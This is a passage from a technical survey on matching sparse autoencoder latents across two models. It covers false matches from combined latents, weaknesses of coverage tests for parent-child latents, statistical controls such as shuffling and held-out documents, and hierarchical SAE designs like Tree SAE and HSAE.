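Suppose model A has a concept that model B lacks, and the concept occurs on five of 10,000 sampled tokens. Suppose also that each of model B's 32,768 latents fires on exactly one sampled token, chosen at random. About 16 of them will fire on one of the concept's five tokens. Each of those latents covers only one of the five, so its activation similarity is $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.45$, well below the usual cutoff. But three latents that fire on three different tokens among the five together score $\sqrt{0.6} = 0.77$, and such a trio exists in more than 99% of samples. If five latents are allowed, there is an 82% chance of a perfect match.

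Real latents don't fire at random, and few fire only once in 10,000 tokens, so this exaggerates the risk of false matches. But it shows why a rule that finds matches for split parents can't be judged by how many extra matches it finds. Weighted sums are even more flexible. A regression that can give each of 32,768 latents its own positive or negative weight has more weights than a sample of 20,000 tokens has data points, so it may fit almost any pattern.

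Klotz and colleagues found that matching scores for untrained SAEs rose steadily as the number of latents grew from 128 to 4,096. This held for both single latents and coalitions, on both sets of images and both models.

Matches in trained dictionaries can also be false. To test them, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs, changing one attribute of a bird or removing one kind of object. A group of latents that represents an attribute should switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. They collected 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, matching scores kept rising up to 2,048 latents, but performance on this test peaked early and then dropped sharply. In everyday scenes, three of the four SAE types did worse on the test at the largest sizes, even though their matching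 scores had improved or levelled off.

One latent matched to "sports ball" appears to be a false match. The four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, but one contained no visible ball. The latent seems to respond to tennis scenes, which usually contain a ball. A larger sample won't reveal this kind of false match if balls and tennis also appear together in it, but it can be detected by editing the ball out of images and checking whether the latent still activates.

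The test has its own errors. Groups matched to attributes that the edit was meant to leave alone still switched on or off in 12% of cases for everyday scenes and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, though the rate for birds is about one in five. Some of the changes for birds may come from imperfect edits, since the researchers estimate that roughly 10% of the bird pairs they didn't flag for review are faulty.

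### Unrelated parents and children

Matching a family instead of a single latent requires knowing which latents belong to it. In *Tree SAE*, Cao and colleagues examine the usual test, activation coverage, which is the share of the child's firings on which the proposed parent also fires:

$$\text{coverage}(p,c) = \frac{\#\{x : h_p(x) > 0 \text{ and } h_c(x) > 0\}}{\#\{x : h_c(x) > 0\}}$$

A pair passes if its coverage is above some threshold. Coverage is the parent's recall as a detector of the child, and it does not measure precision.

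A latent that fires on many inputs can therefore look like the parent of almost any other latent. Cao and colleagues found one that fired on 20% of test tokens and had no recognisable meaning. Most of the narrow latents they could interpret had perfect coverage with it. Another latent fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". The coverage test matched it to two sensible children and a third that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was only weakly active on those words, but the test counts any activity above zero.

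Requiring high precision wouldn't solve this. If quinces are 2% of fruit, the fruit latent has a precision of 2% as a quince detector, even though fruit is the parent. An unrelated latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens may not look much worse. Coverage also misses the families most relevant here, because a fully absorbed parent never fires with its child, so its coverage is zero.

Cao and colleagues also train a probe to detect when the child fires, and take the probe's direction as the child's true direction. They require both latents to have a high cosine with that direction. If a probe for apples pointed along $f+u$, the faithful fruit and apple latents would both have a cosine of 0.71 with it. The political latent failed because the time latent's direction had a low cosine with the political latent's probe. This is good evidence against that pair, but because the condition compares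 directions, it works only within one model or with a reliable map between two models.

Both examples come from the team's own Tree SAE, which lets a latent fire only when its assigned parent does, so high coverage is partly a result of its design. But the team also reports the same kind of false pair in other SAEs.

### Controls for false matches

The most direct control for false matches is to plant some concepts in only one of two synthetic models and count how many of them a rule matches. Planting other concepts in both models shows how many real matches the rule misses. Comparing two rules at the same cutoff is unfair because a rule that can combine latents will usually accept more matches, both real and false. It is fairer to adjust each rule's cutoff until it matches, say, 5% of the concepts planted in only one model, and then compare how many of the shared parent concepts each rule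 finds.

Some of the exclusive concepts should be children of shared parents, because these are harder to reject than unrelated concepts. Suppose both models represent fruit but only model A distinguishes apples. Model B's fruit latent fires on every apple, so its activation similarity with A's apple latent is $\sqrt{0.6} = 0.77$. With a threshold of 0.7, we would accept this pair and wrongly conclude that B has a concept of apples. A transport plan is even more prone to this error, because it must send all of the apple latent's weight somewhere. Allowing some weight to go unmatched, with a penalty, would help. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that such plans are also stable under small changes in the transport cost, but their main experiments use plans that move all the weight.

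In real models, where nobody knows which concepts are exclusive, researchers can use shuffling to estimate how often chance produces a match. They move the target's firing pattern to other documents, which keeps its frequency but breaks its link with the content, and then repeat the whole search. Shuffling only the group that the search has already chosen isn't enough, because the search itself makes accidental fits likely. In the example with five tokens, shuffled targets would also score 0.77, so the original score wouldn't be evidence of a real relationship. Researchers can test a proposed parent and its children in the same way by replacing each child with an unrelated latent of similar frequency.

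The untrained SAE that Klotz and colleagues use provides another estimate of chance matching. It is a stricter baseline than random numbers because its latents still respond to the input. But subtracting its average score corrects only the average and doesn't identify which matches are false.

The simplest safeguard is to choose the partners on one set of documents and score them on a held-out set. In the five-token example, the accidental group's score would fall to near zero, whereas the two latents that make up "fruit" would keep theirs. The data should be split by document, not by token, because tokens from the same document share a topic.

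The second set must also contain enough cases. In a simulation by Suvorikova and colleagues, one type of document with a large effect on the estimates made up 0.5% of the data. Intervals meant to cover the true values 95% of the time did so in only 27.5% of samples of 64 documents, compared with 92.5% of samples of 1,024. A rare child could likewise be missing from a small test set, leaving the researcher with no evidence on whether its latent belongs in the group.

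A cap on group size limits the number of combinations, but it can also hide real matches. Klotz and colleagues use a maximum of three because scores levelled off there. When they allowed 20, half of the bird attributes used five latents or fewer, and very few used more than ten. A parent divided into ten equal pieces would score only $\sqrt{0.3} = 0.55$ with the best three, so the cap would make it wrongly appear unshared. A cap of three also doesn't prevent the accidental match above. Planted concepts could show which caps do more good than harm for a given dictionary size, but held-out inputs would still be necessary.

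When the two models use similar coordinates, latent scaling provides a further check that doesn't rely on the matched latents at all.

### Training dictionaries that need less repair

A matching rule would have fewer mismatches to correct if the dictionaries divided concepts more consistently. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE assigns latents to parents during training and switches a child off whenever its parent is inactive. If "apple" is a child of "fruit", the fruit latent can't be inactive on apples unless the apple latent is too. This rules out full absorption between assigned pairs, but a latent in another branch could still absorb the parent, or the parent could fire only weakly. Each level of the tree must also reconstruct the activation together with the levels above it, much as in a Matryoshka SAE.

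Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs match or beat TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, including in a comparison of four-level versions with 80 active latents per input. So the improvement over ordinary SAEs seems real, but the advantage over nested dictionaries is less clear. Their main tests measure the quality of single dictionaries and don't include matching two Tree SAEs trained from different seeds.

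Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, use splitting instead of trying to remove it. Their Hierarchical SAE (HSAE) trains several dictionaries of increasing size together. On Gemma-2-2B there were four, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents and a target of 50 active latents in each. Every 5,000 training steps, each latent chooses the most similar latent in the next smaller dictionary as its parent, except for the 20% with the weakest similarity, which remain unassigned. An extra loss, with a weight of 0.01, asks each parent's contribution to equal the sum of its children's:

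$$\Bigl\lVert h_p(x)\,d_p - \sum_{c} h_c(x)\,d_c \Bigr\rVert^2$$

This builds the match between one latent and several into training. Luo and colleagues report that the resulting links are more coherent than links inferred afterwards between separately trained SAEs, with similar reconstruction quality. The method improves agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, but only when they are trained together.

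The extra loss does little to prevent absorption among the children. On an apple, the faithful, absorbed and split codes all add up to $f+u$, so the loss is the same for each code if all the latents involved have the same parent. The loss does penalize the parent for missing apples, since the squared difference rises from 1 to 2 when the parent is inactive. But if the smaller dictionary also has an absorbing apple latent, the larger dictionary's apple latent will probably have that latent as its parent, and the loss will no longer penalize "fruit" for missing apples.

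Neither design has been shown to make separately trained dictionaries of two models easier to match. C²R, a 2026 method by Jin and colleagues that Suvorikova and colleagues cite, addresses agreement more directly by training SAEs to be consistent across runs. Even a large gain in consistency would need checking against planted parent concepts, because two dictionaries can agree perfectly when both absorb "fruit" into "apple".
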